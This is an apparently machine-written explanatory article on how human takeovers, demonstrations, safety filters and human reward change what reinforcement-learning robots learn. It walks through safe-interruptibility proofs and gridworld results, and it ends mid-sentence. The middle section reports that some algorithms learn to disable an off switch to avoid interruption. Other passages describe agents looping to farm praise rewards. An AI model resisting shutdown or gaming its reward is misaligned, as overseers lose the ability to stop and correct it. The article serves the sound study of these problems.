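# How human interventions and demonstrations change what a reinforcement-learning robot learns

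## How a robot learns action values, and how a person can take part

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward that scores what happened, and over many attempts learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. Engineers use it to train robots for jobs that are hard to program by hand, such as fitting a belt over pulleys or wiping a table around a cup. But trial and error on a physical robot takes hours, and some errors cause damage. So people often help by taking over the controls when the robot is about to fail, demonstrating the whole task, suggesting the next move, or signaling whether the last move was good or bad.

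A person's help changes what the robot does while the person is there, but its effect on what the robot learns is less obvious. The robot may learn the same thing sooner, or it may learn something else, and the person's advice may be poor. The result depends largely on the algorithm and on where the help enters it, so this section explains those mechanics first. Below, the *learner* is the robot or program in training, and the *advisor* is the person or artificial agent that helps it.

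In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) trace the idea of teaching a machine through advice to John McCarthy's 1959 "Advice Taker", a system that could learn by being told. Lin (1991) applied the idea to reinforcement-learning robots in *Programming Robots Using Reinforcement Learning and Teaching*, arguing that teaching makes learning faster and less hazardous. Surveys, including Najar and Chetouani's and *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* by Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), have since classified the many methods by where the help enters the learner.

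### The value table and two ways to update it

In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) use a small household task. A robot arm has to wipe both halves of a table with a sponge, moving a cup out of the way. The *state* describes the situation at one moment: what the hand holds, where the hand and cup are, and which halves are clean. In each of the 53 possible states, the robot picks one of seven *actions*: get, drop, go home, go left, go right, clean, or abort. It receives a *reward* of 1 for finishing the job and −1 for a mistake from which it cannot continue, such as trying to pick something up with a full hand. Every other step earns −0.01, so finishing in fewer steps gives a higher total.

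The *discount factor*, γ, sets how much future rewards count. Cruz and colleagues set it to 0.9, so a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. The *value table*, or Q-table, holds one number for each pair of state and action, here 371 numbers. Each number, Q(s, a), is the robot's current estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. In this experiment, the robot takes the action with the highest value nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random. Without these random steps, called exploration, the robot might never learn that an action with a low estimated value is in fact good.

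After each step, the learner corrects one number in the table. There are two standard rules for this. In both, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the learner corrects in each update.

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a))

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Q-learning looks up the highest value available in the new state. SARSA uses the value of a′, the action that the robot actually takes next. (The name spells out the sequence state, action, reward, state, action.)

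One step shows how much this can matter. Suppose the arm holds the sponge over the left half of the table, the cup stands on the right, and the robot cleans. Cleaning in that state has a current value of 0.5, and the reward is −0.01. In the new state, the best action is to take the sponge home, with a value of 0.8, but the robot makes one of its random moves and goes right, which has a value of only 0.2. The learning rate is 0.3, as in the experiment by Cruz and colleagues, but the action values are made up.

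- Under Q-learning the new estimate is −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.71. That is 0.21 above the old value, so the entry rises by 0.3 × 0.21 to 0.563.
- Under SARSA the new estimate is −0.01 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.17. That is 0.33 below the old value, so the entry falls by 0.3 × 0.33 to 0.401.

The same experience raises a Q-learning robot's estimate of the value of cleaning and lowers a SARSA robot's. Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it estimates the reward the best policy would earn, whatever the robot does, so it ignores the random move. SARSA estimates the reward the robot will earn if it keeps behaving as it does now, including its random moves, which makes it *on-policy*.

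The gap may remain even with more practice. The textbook section *On-Policy Learning* describes a robot near the top of a flight of stairs. The shortest route may run along the edge, and a robot that never made a random move could take it safely. A SARSA robot that keeps exploring will learn to stay away from the stairs, because it would sometimes stumble down them. The section also reports the values each algorithm approaches in a small grid world, where the best route goes up from the start but passes through a square where a random step is very dangerous.

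| Algorithm | Value of going right | Value of going up | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 | up |
| SARSA, 10% random steps | 13.04 | 13.95 | up |
| SARSA, 20% random steps | 9.27 | 7.90 | right |

So the amount of exploration alone can change the policy that SARSA arrives at, while it leaves Q-learning's end point where it was. (If the random steps fade away during training, and the learner still tries everything often enough, SARSA approaches the optimal values as well.)

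If an advisor stops the robot's random move to the right in the table-wiping step and sends it home, the next action has a value of 0.8, and the SARSA entry rises to 0.563, the same as under Q-learning. If a bad advisor instead blocks the trip home and sends the arm right, the SARSA entry falls to 0.401, while the Q-learning entry is still 0.563. In this single step, the advisor's choice of the next action therefore affects the SARSA table but not the Q-learning table. A proof is needed to establish whether learning still converges under repeated overrides.

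### When there are too many states to list

A robot that works from camera images cannot keep a table of values, because it will hardly ever receive the same image twice. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used replacement, a system called HIL-SERL. In this system, a neural network called the *critic* takes in a state and an action and estimates the action's value. Training pushes that estimate towards r + γ Q(s′, a′), much as in the two rules above. Because the robot's movements are continuous, it cannot pick the best action from a short list. A second network, the *actor*, therefore holds the policy, and training shifts it towards actions that the critic rates highly, with a bonus for keeping some randomness. The *replay buffer* stores past transitions, each consisting of a state, the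 action executed there, the reward and the next state. The learner reuses these transitions many times, so it gets far more corrections from an hour of robot time than it would by using each transition once.

In the critic's target, a′ comes from the current actor rather than from the next action in the recording. This makes the method off-policy, which is why the learner can train on movements a person made.

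With a table, Q-learning finds an optimal policy as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every state (and a few weaker conditions hold), so replaying bad actions does no harm. In a network, a correction for one state also shifts the estimates for many others, so a long run of bad experiences can lower the estimated values of good actions. Lin (1992) saw this problem in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, the paper that introduced experience replay. Lin's remedy was to skip stored actions that the current policy would be very unlikely to choose, and Q-learning with replay performed badly without that filter. Guarantees for tables are therefore only a guide to what a robot with a critic will do.

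### Where a person's help enters

Najar and Chetouani describe learning as a sequence in which the learner uses rewards to estimate values, values to determine a policy, and the policy to make a decision. A person can help at any of these stages. If the learner has a replay buffer, a person can also help through the data stored in it.

*Action advice* is a suggestion about what to do next. In its simplest form, the advisor names an action, the robot takes it, and the robot then updates its action values as usual. In the basic set-up of Cruz and colleagues, the advisor does this with a probability of 0.25. Najar and Chetouani call the approach decision biasing and stress that it changes none of the learner's internal variables, so the value of the suggested action still depends on the rewards that follow. Some other designs turn advice into if-then rules that act on the values directly, for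 instance by requiring that a certain action be worth at least 1 under certain conditions.

In an *override*, the advisor's action replaces the one the learner proposed. In a *takeover*, a person controls the robot for a longer stretch. Other methods blend the person's action with the robot's. In one that Najar and Chetouani review, the robot executes a weighted average of its own movement and the supervisor's.

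A takeover changes the action the robot executes and, nearly always, the data it learns from. Luo and colleagues keep two replay buffers, one that starts out with human demonstrations and one for experience gathered during training, and draw half of each training batch from each. A person's steps during a takeover go into both buffers, while the robot's own steps go only into the experience buffer. Because the demonstration buffer is normally smaller, the learner revisits a human step more often than one of its own, so the person influences learning much more than their time in control would suggest.

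More recent systems use takeovers in additional ways. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), interventions shape where the robot collects data, which corrective actions it executes and how the resulting transitions influence learning. *ReF-HIL* (2026) lists methods that penalise the behaviour leading up to an intervention, others that assign the human action a higher value than the action it replaced, and others that push the policy directly towards the correction. *Res-HIL* (2026) trains a small corrective policy on top of a fixed one. It uses the timing of a takeover to shape the reward, and the person's movements to supervise the corrective policy directly. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions as reference signals for policy updates rather than as demonstrations or replay samples. Readers need to know which of these methods a robot's designers chose to understand how it learned from takeovers,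 and a finding about one method may not hold for another.

A *demonstration* is a recording of the task from start to finish. Najar and Chetouani distinguish it from advice because the teacher has to carry out the task to demonstrate it, while advice only has to communicate something about the task. In the system of Luo and colleagues, 20 to 30 demonstrations are added as data before the robot starts to practise. Designers can also use demonstrations to influence the policy, by training a network to imitate them, or to influence the reward. *CueLearner* (2025) mentions a large family of methods that derive an extra reward signal from demonstrations. In HIL-SERL, people also drive the robot at the start to collect examples of success and failure, which are used to train the image classifier that later determines the reward.

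*Human reward* is a number or a good/bad signal that a person gives for something the robot has already done. In Sophie's Kitchen, an experiment described by Bignold and colleagues, a simulated agent learns to bake a cake while a person draws a green bar to praise it or a red bar to punish it. The length of the bar sets the size of the reward. The obvious way to use this signal is to add it to the task reward, and the ordinary updates then spread it back to earlier actions. Adding human reward changes the learner's goal, and so may change its best policy, unless the designer restricts the form of the additions.

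Some researchers prefer to treat the signal as a judgement of one action. They then adjust the value of that action, or leave the values as they are and change the policy. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes policy shaping, which changes the policy. The learner adds up the feedback for each state and action and turns the totals into a second policy, using an assumed *consistency of feedback*, the probability that a given piece of feedback is right. It then multiplies this policy by the one based on its own values. For example, if the learner's own values give two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the feedback gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, which rescale to 0.27 and 0.73. The robot now favours the action that the person liked. Less reliable feedback should bring the second policy closer to an even split, so that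 it changes the result less.

### Speed, end point and the advisor's presence

A report that human help improved a robot's performance can mean three different things. One is that the robot learned *faster*, reaching the values and policy it would have reached alone but in fewer attempts. An advisor who suggests actions to a Q-learning robot that stores its values in a table should have this effect, provided that the robot still gets to try every action in every state, because the advice changes which entries the robot updates first but not the rule for updating them.

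Or the help may have changed the *end point*, the values and policy that the algorithm would approach with unlimited experience. The SARSA robots in the grid world had different end points because they explored at different rates. An advisor can also change the end point by continuing to step in or by giving praise that alters the reward. The new end point may be better or worse than the original.

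The remaining possibility is that the robot behaves better only while the advisor is present. If the advisor catches the robot every time it rolls towards the stairs, the robot will have an excellent safety record during training but may have learned nothing about stairs, since it never experienced a fall. With SARSA, the table may even hold accurate values, but they are values for the robot and advisor acting together. The only way to find out is to test the robot without the advisor.

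Faster learning is harder to distinguish from a better final result. Lin (1991), in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, reported separately that experience replay, learned models of the environment and teaching could improve the learning rate and "in many cases even the asymptotic performance", the level at which learning settles. Comparing final levels requires training until progress levels off, which is expensive on physical robots. Luo and colleagues argue that takeovers are crucial when the policy is stuck in a local optimum, a behaviour that is better than any similar one but worse than the best available. They say that escaping without help would take a significant amount of time. On that description, the person saves time but does not change the level the robot eventually reaches. The distinction hardly matters to someone with two hours of robot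 time, and a training curve that stops after two hours cannot show whether the unaided robot would have escaped in a week or never.

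## Proofs about overridden actions

In the table-wiping example, when an advisor replaced one of the robot's actions, an entry changed in the SARSA table but not in the Q-learning table. In a full training run, a person may step in thousands of times, often in the same few situations, so one step reveals little about what the robot eventually learns. Two papers prove results about this eventual outcome, mainly for learners that store their values in a table and have unlimited experience. The results don't cover how quickly the robot learns.

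### A warehouse robot in the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot with two jobs. It can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6, or go outside for no reward and then carry in a box for a reward of 1. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back inside, so it gets a reward of 0. Carrying boxes has the higher reward because it is the more important job, but the interruptions may teach the robot to stay inside.

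Whether interventions change what the robot learns depends on the algorithm and on what goes into the log. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, every attempt ends after one job or one shutdown, and "stop" is one of the robot's actions. We leave out random exploration to keep the calculations short.

- With Q-learning and a log of executed actions, rainy days update the entry for stopping, because that is what the robot did. The entry for carrying only ever receives the reward of 1. Going out is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the robot goes out.
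- With SARSA and a log of executed actions, carrying is also worth 1 and stopping 0. But SARSA values going out by the action that comes next, which is carrying half the time and stopping half the time. That gives 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45, so the robot stays in.
- With Q-learning and a log of proposed actions, a rainy day counts as an attempt at carrying that paid nothing. The entry for carrying averages out at 0.5, and going out is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This robot stays in too.

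| Algorithm and log | Carry a box | Go out | Sort boxes | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, executed action | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | go out |
| SARSA, executed action | 1 | 0.45 | 0.6 | stay in |
| Q-learning, proposed action | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.6 | stay in |

The two robots that stay inside behave alike, but only the SARSA table still has the right value for carrying a box without interruptions. SARSA's decision changes once the person stops the robot more than one time in three, because 0.9 × 2/3 equals the 0.6 reward for sorting.

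If the person keeps stopping the robot in the rain, staying in is the better policy, because 0.6 is more than 0.45, but going out is better if the owner builds a roof over the yard. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn the task as it would be without interruptions, and they call a learner that does so *safely interruptible*.

Their definition has three ingredients. A function I(s) gives the chance that an interruption starts in state s. An interruption policy picks the robot's actions during the interruption. A number θ, between 0 and 1, is the chance that an interruption takes effect once someone has called for it. The robot then acts according to this mixture:

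executed policy = θ I(s) × interruption policy + (1 − θ I(s)) × learner's own policy

A learner is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and every interruption policy, there is a schedule raising θ towards 1 under which the learner's own policy still becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task. After many interruptions, it should act as if there will be no more. Even an operator who always drives the robot the wrong way should make no difference to what it eventually learns.

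Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning meets this definition, provided that the robot keeps trying every action in every state and that its own random exploration fades away. Q-learning's target does not depend on who chose the action, so interruptions change how often each Q-value is updated but not what it converges to.

SARSA is not safely interruptible, for the reason shown in the warehouse example. To fix this, the learner only needs to compute the target with a next action drawn from its own policy instead of the one executed. In the warehouse, the target for going out would then always use the value of carrying a box, even on rainy days, and going out would be worth 0.9 again.

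Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted attempts from the data is likely to introduce a bias of its own. For instance, if a person steps in mainly when an attempt is going badly, the remaining attempts will make a risky route look better than it is.

### A general model of overrides

Interruptions of this kind depend only on the state. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) allows almost any kind of override. It starts from a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning task, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The paper adds a function to this model, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without overrides, this probability is π(a | s).

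The function can describe a person's takeover, a rule that forbids certain actions, a damaged motor or the robot's own exploration noise. Because it takes the whole policy as an input, it can also describe an advisor who inspects the policy and reacts to what the robot would do elsewhere. Langlois and Everitt use *virtual policy* for the learner's own policy, which proposes actions, and *empirical policy* for the policy that results from the overrides and produces the executed actions.

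Several definitions of the best policy agree in an ordinary task, but they no longer agree when the executed action can differ from the proposed one.

Q-learning looks for values that satisfy Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, ·)], where R is the expected reward and E averages over the possible next states. P_A appears nowhere in this equation. The solution is therefore the optimum of the task without overrides, whatever the overrides are. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning reaches it with probability 1 if the robot executes every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. (Using 1/n for the nth update of an entry is suitable.)

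SARSA's update uses the next action, a′, which under overrides could be either the learner's choice or the action that replaces it. To fix this, Orseau and Armstrong proposed *Virtual SARSA*, which draws a′ from the learner's own policy. It converges to the same optimum as Q-learning, as long as the learner's policy gradually becomes greedy, meaning it always picks the action with the highest value.

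*Empirical SARSA* uses the action that the robot executed next. For any fixed policy, its values are correct for the robot and the advisor acting together from the next step onwards. But Q(s, a) is still the value of action a if the robot executes it now. A learner that picks the highest Q(s, a) therefore accounts for later overrides but not for a possible override of the action it is choosing.

Some algorithms don't use action values. An evolution strategy, for example, tries out whole policies and keeps changing them in the direction that brings more reward. This maximises reward directly and takes every override into account.

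| Algorithm | Allows for an override of the current action | Allows for later overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | no |
| Virtual SARSA | no | no |
| Empirical SARSA | no | yes |
| Evolution strategy | yes | yes |

Langlois and Everitt also tested a contrarian advisor, whose overrides favour whichever actions the policy makes unlikely. The robot makes one choice among three actions, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Q-learning and both forms of SARSA learned to choose the best action. Empirical SARSA behaves like Q-learning here because the task has no later steps. The advisor nearly always replaced the best action with one of the other two, so these robots averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to give the worst action a probability of 0.65 and the best one a probability of 0.02, and averaged 0.55. Without the advisor, however, its policy would average about −0.63, while the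 other three would average 1.

The values that Empirical SARSA is meant to find may also not exist. In an example from the same paper, action 1 gives a reward of 2 and ends the task, action 2 gives a reward of −2 and ends the task, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the robot choose again. The advisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy is certain to choose action 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that always picks action 1 values action 3 at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. This is higher than the value of action 1, which is 2, so the robot should switch to action 3. Once it always picks action 3, the advisor steps in, the value of action 3 falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the robot should switch back. Mixing the two actions does not help, because action 3 then still has a higher value than action 1.

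A human advisor is unlikely to cause exactly this, because they would have to know the robot's policy and react to a probability of exactly 1. Orseau and Armstrong show that SARSA's values do settle when interruptions depend only on the state.

### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already introduced two small tasks in which it matters whether a learner takes overrides into account. In Off-Switch, a robot walks through a narrow corridor to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. An interruption in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the robot in place until the episode ends. The robot can disable the interruption by taking a longer route and pressing a button, but the designers want it to leave the button alone.

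In Whisky-Gold, a robot on its way to gold worth 50 can drink whisky for a reward of 5. If it drinks, it then moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Here the designers want the robot to take into account how the whisky would change its actions, and to walk around it.

Langlois and Everitt trained their four algorithms on slightly modified versions of both tasks.

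| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual SARSA | no | yes |
| Empirical SARSA | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

The results match the theory, although individual runs of virtual SARSA on Off-Switch fluctuated between strategies, probably because the learning rate was fixed. In another experiment, a supervisor checked the robot's policy in simulation, and the algorithms again differed as expected from their objectives.

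No algorithm gets both tasks right, because each one either allows for changed actions or does not, and the tasks require opposite choices. The robot's experience doesn't show that it should disregard interruptions but avoid drunkenness, so the designer has to supply that distinction. One way is to log the action that the robot proposed in the whisky task. The random moves caused by drinking then become part of how the world responds, and Q-learning will learn to avoid the whisky. This works only if the change to the action depends on what the policy would do in the current state, and not on the rest of the policy.

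One possible explanation for these results is the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning, and the earlier experiments by Leike and colleagues fit it well. A2C, an on-policy system, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy system with a neural network, did not. Rainbow also drank the whisky, but stopped when the researchers swapped in a SARSA update.

To predict where a learner ends up, one has to know which entry it updates after an override and which next action its target uses. Knowing whether it is on-policy or off-policy is not enough. Virtual SARSA is on-policy, since its a′ comes from the learner's current policy, but it ends up where Q-learning does. Empirical SARSA and evolution strategies are both on-policy, but they end up in different places. Q-learning is off-policy, yet in the warehouse it stayed inside when its log held proposed actions.

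Two details of the Rainbow experiments support this. Leike and colleagues switched off multi-step returns, a common refinement that adds up the rewards from several executed steps before using a value estimate. With three-step returns, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because those rewards already reflected the drunken moves. Rainbow disregarded the interruptions only after a small code change made it learn from the executed action instead of the proposed one.

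The theorems don't cover policy-gradient methods such as A2C, which adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tried one of them, REINFORCE, with the contrarian advisor. REINFORCE ended with a different policy from all the other algorithms, and they left the explanation to future work.

### Proposed and executed actions in the log

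When the log holds the proposed action, the advisor effectively becomes part of the robot's environment. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the formula for this. If ρ(ã | a) is the probability that the robot executes ã after proposing a, then the learner faces new transition probabilities:

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, ã) ρ(ã | a), summed over all executed actions ã

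Q-learning then converges to the optimal policy for this altered world. This made the warehouse robot too cautious, but it can also make a robot reckless.

A robot can choose between a safe route worth 0.5 and a shortcut. On the shortcut, a person rescues it in time 90% of the time, and it earns 0.8. The other 10% of the time, the rescue comes too late, and it earns −1. If the log records each rescued run as the robot's own success, the shortcut has an estimated value of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.62, so the robot prefers it to the safe route, even though the shortcut is worth −1 without the person.

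Rescuing the robot more reliably during training can produce a worse policy if the person then leaves. The shortcut's value exceeds the safe route's once the person rescues the robot more than five times in six. At a rescue rate of 80%, the shortcut's value would be only 0.44, and the robot would learn to take the safe route.

Now suppose the log records executed actions, and the person's correction is a movement such as turning back from a ledge. The entry for continuing along the shortcut receives only the failures, so it goes to −1, while the entry for turning back goes to 0.8. The robot has learned something useful if it can turn back on its own. But if the person picked the robot up by hand, none of the robot's actions corresponds to the rescue, and the designer has to decide how to record it.

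Engineers face the same choice when a program overrides the robot. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learner updates the value of the action it proposed. The paper assumes a perfect filter, which steps in only when an action would take the robot out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe indefinitely.

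Under that assumption, they prove that the robot never fails during training and that standard algorithms still converge. The resulting policy, run through the same filter, earns as much reward as the best safe policy. The filter does not reduce long-run reward because it leaves every safe action unchanged, so every safe policy remains available. In simulated tasks, they saw no safety violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of robots trained without a filter.

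This is a strong result, but a person is an imperfect filter who gets tired, changes habits, steps in when there is no danger and sometimes misses real danger. A program may be imperfect too. In *FAITH* (2026), the policy learns from the likelihood of its proposed actions and the rewards it earned after filtering, so it adapts to the interventions. But the filter is a learned approximation, and the paper notes that its theoretical guarantee does not extend to the deployed controller.

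The result also holds only if the filter stays on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy has learned to work with it. Human intervention usually doesn't meet this condition, because the person is expected to stop helping eventually.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the executed action, since otherwise the critic attributes outcomes to actions the robot never performed. The textbook adds that a policy trained behind a filter may still come to rely on the filter. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes another drawback of logging the action the policy proposed. Many different unsafe proposals can lead to the same executed action, and so the same outcome. The critic then has little basis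 for distinguishing a slightly unsafe proposal from an extremely unsafe one, and may overvalue both.

This advice is compatible with the theorem of Oh and colleagues because the better method depends on how the robot will be deployed. Logging proposed actions suits a robot that will always work behind the same filter, while Q-learning on executed actions is better for one that will have to work alone. A third option is to penalise the robot for each intervention, but *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) proves that avoiding interventions can still allow many policies, including poor ones.

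### Actions that the advisor never allows

The guarantee for Q-learning depends on the robot executing every action in every state infinitely often. An advisor can easily prevent that. Suppose the person in the warehouse stops the robot every time it goes outside, whether or not it is raining. The robot never carries a box, so the entry for carrying keeps the value the programmer gave it before training.

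If that initial guess was 0, Q-learning values going out at 0, and the robot stays inside for good. If the guess was 5, it values going out at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the robot goes out every time, gets stopped, earns nothing and never corrects the mistake. SARSA on executed actions would value going out at 0 in either case, because the next executed action is always to stop. A strict advisor can therefore change what Q-learning converges to, and can even make the result depend on an arbitrary initial guess.

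More random exploration by the robot does not solve this. Langlois and Everitt point out that the condition applies to executed actions, and an advisor can override actions the robot proposes at random as well as those it proposes deliberately.

Orseau and Armstrong address this by keeping θ below 1 during learning. In one of their schedules, the robot explores at random with probability 1/√n on its nth visit to a state, and disregards an interruption with the same probability. If there are four actions, the robot then has a 1/(4n) chance of executing a blocked action that it rates poorly. These chances add up to infinity, as the proof requires, but very slowly. Over a million visits to the state, the robot would execute the blocked action about 3.6 times on average.

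The schedule also means that on the hundredth visit the robot ignores one interruption in ten. That is acceptable in a proof or a simulation, but a stop button that fails this often on a physical robot defeats its purpose, and the blocked actions are often ones nobody wants the robot to try even once.

The condition is easier to satisfy if the advisor's rule depends on how the robot reached its current state. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) studies supervisors that block actions based on earlier moves. Chen proves that, in a known environment without randomness, every action in every state keeps some chance of being tried if and only if the action is permitted after at least one permitted route to that state.

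Chen illustrates this on a four-by-four grid, with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. A supervisor who forbids two consecutive moves to the right passes the test. A robot that moves right from the start may not move right again, but it may move right from the same square if it got there by going down, right and up. A supervisor who allows a move to the right only immediately after a move down fails, because no downward move leads into the top row, so the robot can never try moving right along it.

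The condition guarantees a correct table, but the robot can behave well without one. If an advisor blocks only bad actions and the initial guesses are low, the table's values for those actions stay wrong, but the robot still prefers the right actions. Problems can arise when an advisor always blocks the best action or a programmer starts the table with high values. Other proofs don't require the robot to try everything. They instead bound its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, when it can consult an advisor.

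### Overrides of a robot with a memory

The proofs for value tables also assume that the robot observes the full state, but a drone in traffic may lose track of another aircraft for a few seconds and have to remember that aircraft's position. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends Langlois and Everitt's model to this situation. The simulated drone in the paper has a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations from one step to the next. A supervisor sometimes takes over the steering for a second or two.

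During an override, the policy keeps proposing actions that the drone does not execute, so the method excludes those steps from the part of the update that assigns credit or blame to the policy's actions. The critic still learns from the whole logged flight, including the supervisor's part.

Problems remained after the drone regained control. The researchers flew each scenario twice, once with an override and once without. In 15% of the pairs, a drone using a standard recurrent network collided after the override but not in the undisturbed flight. Some of these collisions happened because the supervisor had left the drone in a different place. But when the researchers copied the network's memory from an interrupted flight into the matching undisturbed flight, without moving the drone, the collision rate still rose by 4.6%. Clearing the memory after the override made things worse because it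 also erased useful information.

It helped to tell the network when the supervisor had replaced its action and what the network had proposed. Three designs that process this information separately cut the 15% to between 4% and 6%. Training with overrides was the same for all the networks and excluded overridden steps, so wrongly credited actions are unlikely to explain the difference.

The supervisor's quality mattered too. When a supervisor steered away from the goal and towards other aircraft for 20 steps, the overridden flight failed and the undisturbed one succeeded in 30% of the pairs, compared with about 18% when the supervisor kept as far as possible from other aircraft. One long override also did more harm than several short ones of the same total length, with 48% of flights lost after a single 20-step override and about 30% after four 5-step overrides.

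These results come from a simplified two-dimensional simulation, and most of the supervisors were programs. In a small test with one human operator and 40 flights per design, the share of lost flights fell from about 65% with the standard network to 21–25% with the new designs.

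## Proofs about human reward, demonstrations and fallible advisors

An override changes what the robot does, but praise or scolding changes the reward itself, so even Q-learning may end with a different policy.

### Praise in a corridor

A robot in a corridor gets a reward of 10 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end, which ends the attempt. To help, a person adds a reward of 1 for every step to the right. The discount factor is 0.99.

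One step from the goal, the robot can finish and collect 1 + 10 = 11. It can also step left, step right again, and repeat this forever. The steps to the left earn nothing, and the steps to the right earn

0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

So the best policy never reaches the goal. More training won't help, since the robot's values are correct for the reward it receives. The person also made no mistake about any single move, praising only steps in the right direction.

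This has happened in practice. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a learner to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

In the corridor, looping is worth more than finishing only if the discount factor is above about 0.956. At 0.9, the loop is worth just 4.7, so the robot would finish. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such looping the "positive circuits" problem and trace it to high discount factors combined with people's tendency to give positive reward. But lowering the discount factor also makes the robot neglect rewards that arrive late. At 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives 50 steps from now counts for only about 0.05.

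### Additions that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A move to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel in pairs:

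[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts it, and the later terms cancel in the same way. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, which depends on where the robot starts, not on what it does. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

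If the potential in the corridor is minus the number of steps to the goal, moving right from two steps away adds 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01 to the reward, and moving back adds 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98. For a robot that starts one step from the goal and moves left and right forever, the discounted sum of these additions is exactly 1, which is −Φ(s₀).

| Added reward | Finish at once | Step left and right forever |
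|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 0 |
| +1 for each step right | 11 | about 50 |
| potential-based | 11 | 1 |

With the potential-based reward, finishing is better by 10 points, just as it was with no added reward.

The sum cancels completely only if the state that ends the task has a potential of 0. Otherwise an extra term remains, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) note in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*. If the task can end in several states, this term could make the robot prefer the wrong one.

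Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can lead to a worse policy in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may still be able to use such a change safely. For example, the person's +1 would do no harm in a corridor where the robot cannot move left.

Spontaneous human reward seldom has the safe form. The person in the corridor would have to take back nearly all the praise for an advance whenever the robot retreats, and do so consistently for hours. But people tend to praise correct moves, including a return to the path after leaving it. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs, and 36 gave feedback that gave at least one loop a net positive reward.

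### Advice as initial values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that potential-based rewards have the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. The result compares two Q-learning robots that have the same experience. One receives the potential-based reward F at every step. The other never receives F, but its designer adds Φ(s) to every Q-value for state s before training. Each update then changes the corresponding Q-values of both robots by the same amount.

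To see why, look at the error that the first robot corrects:

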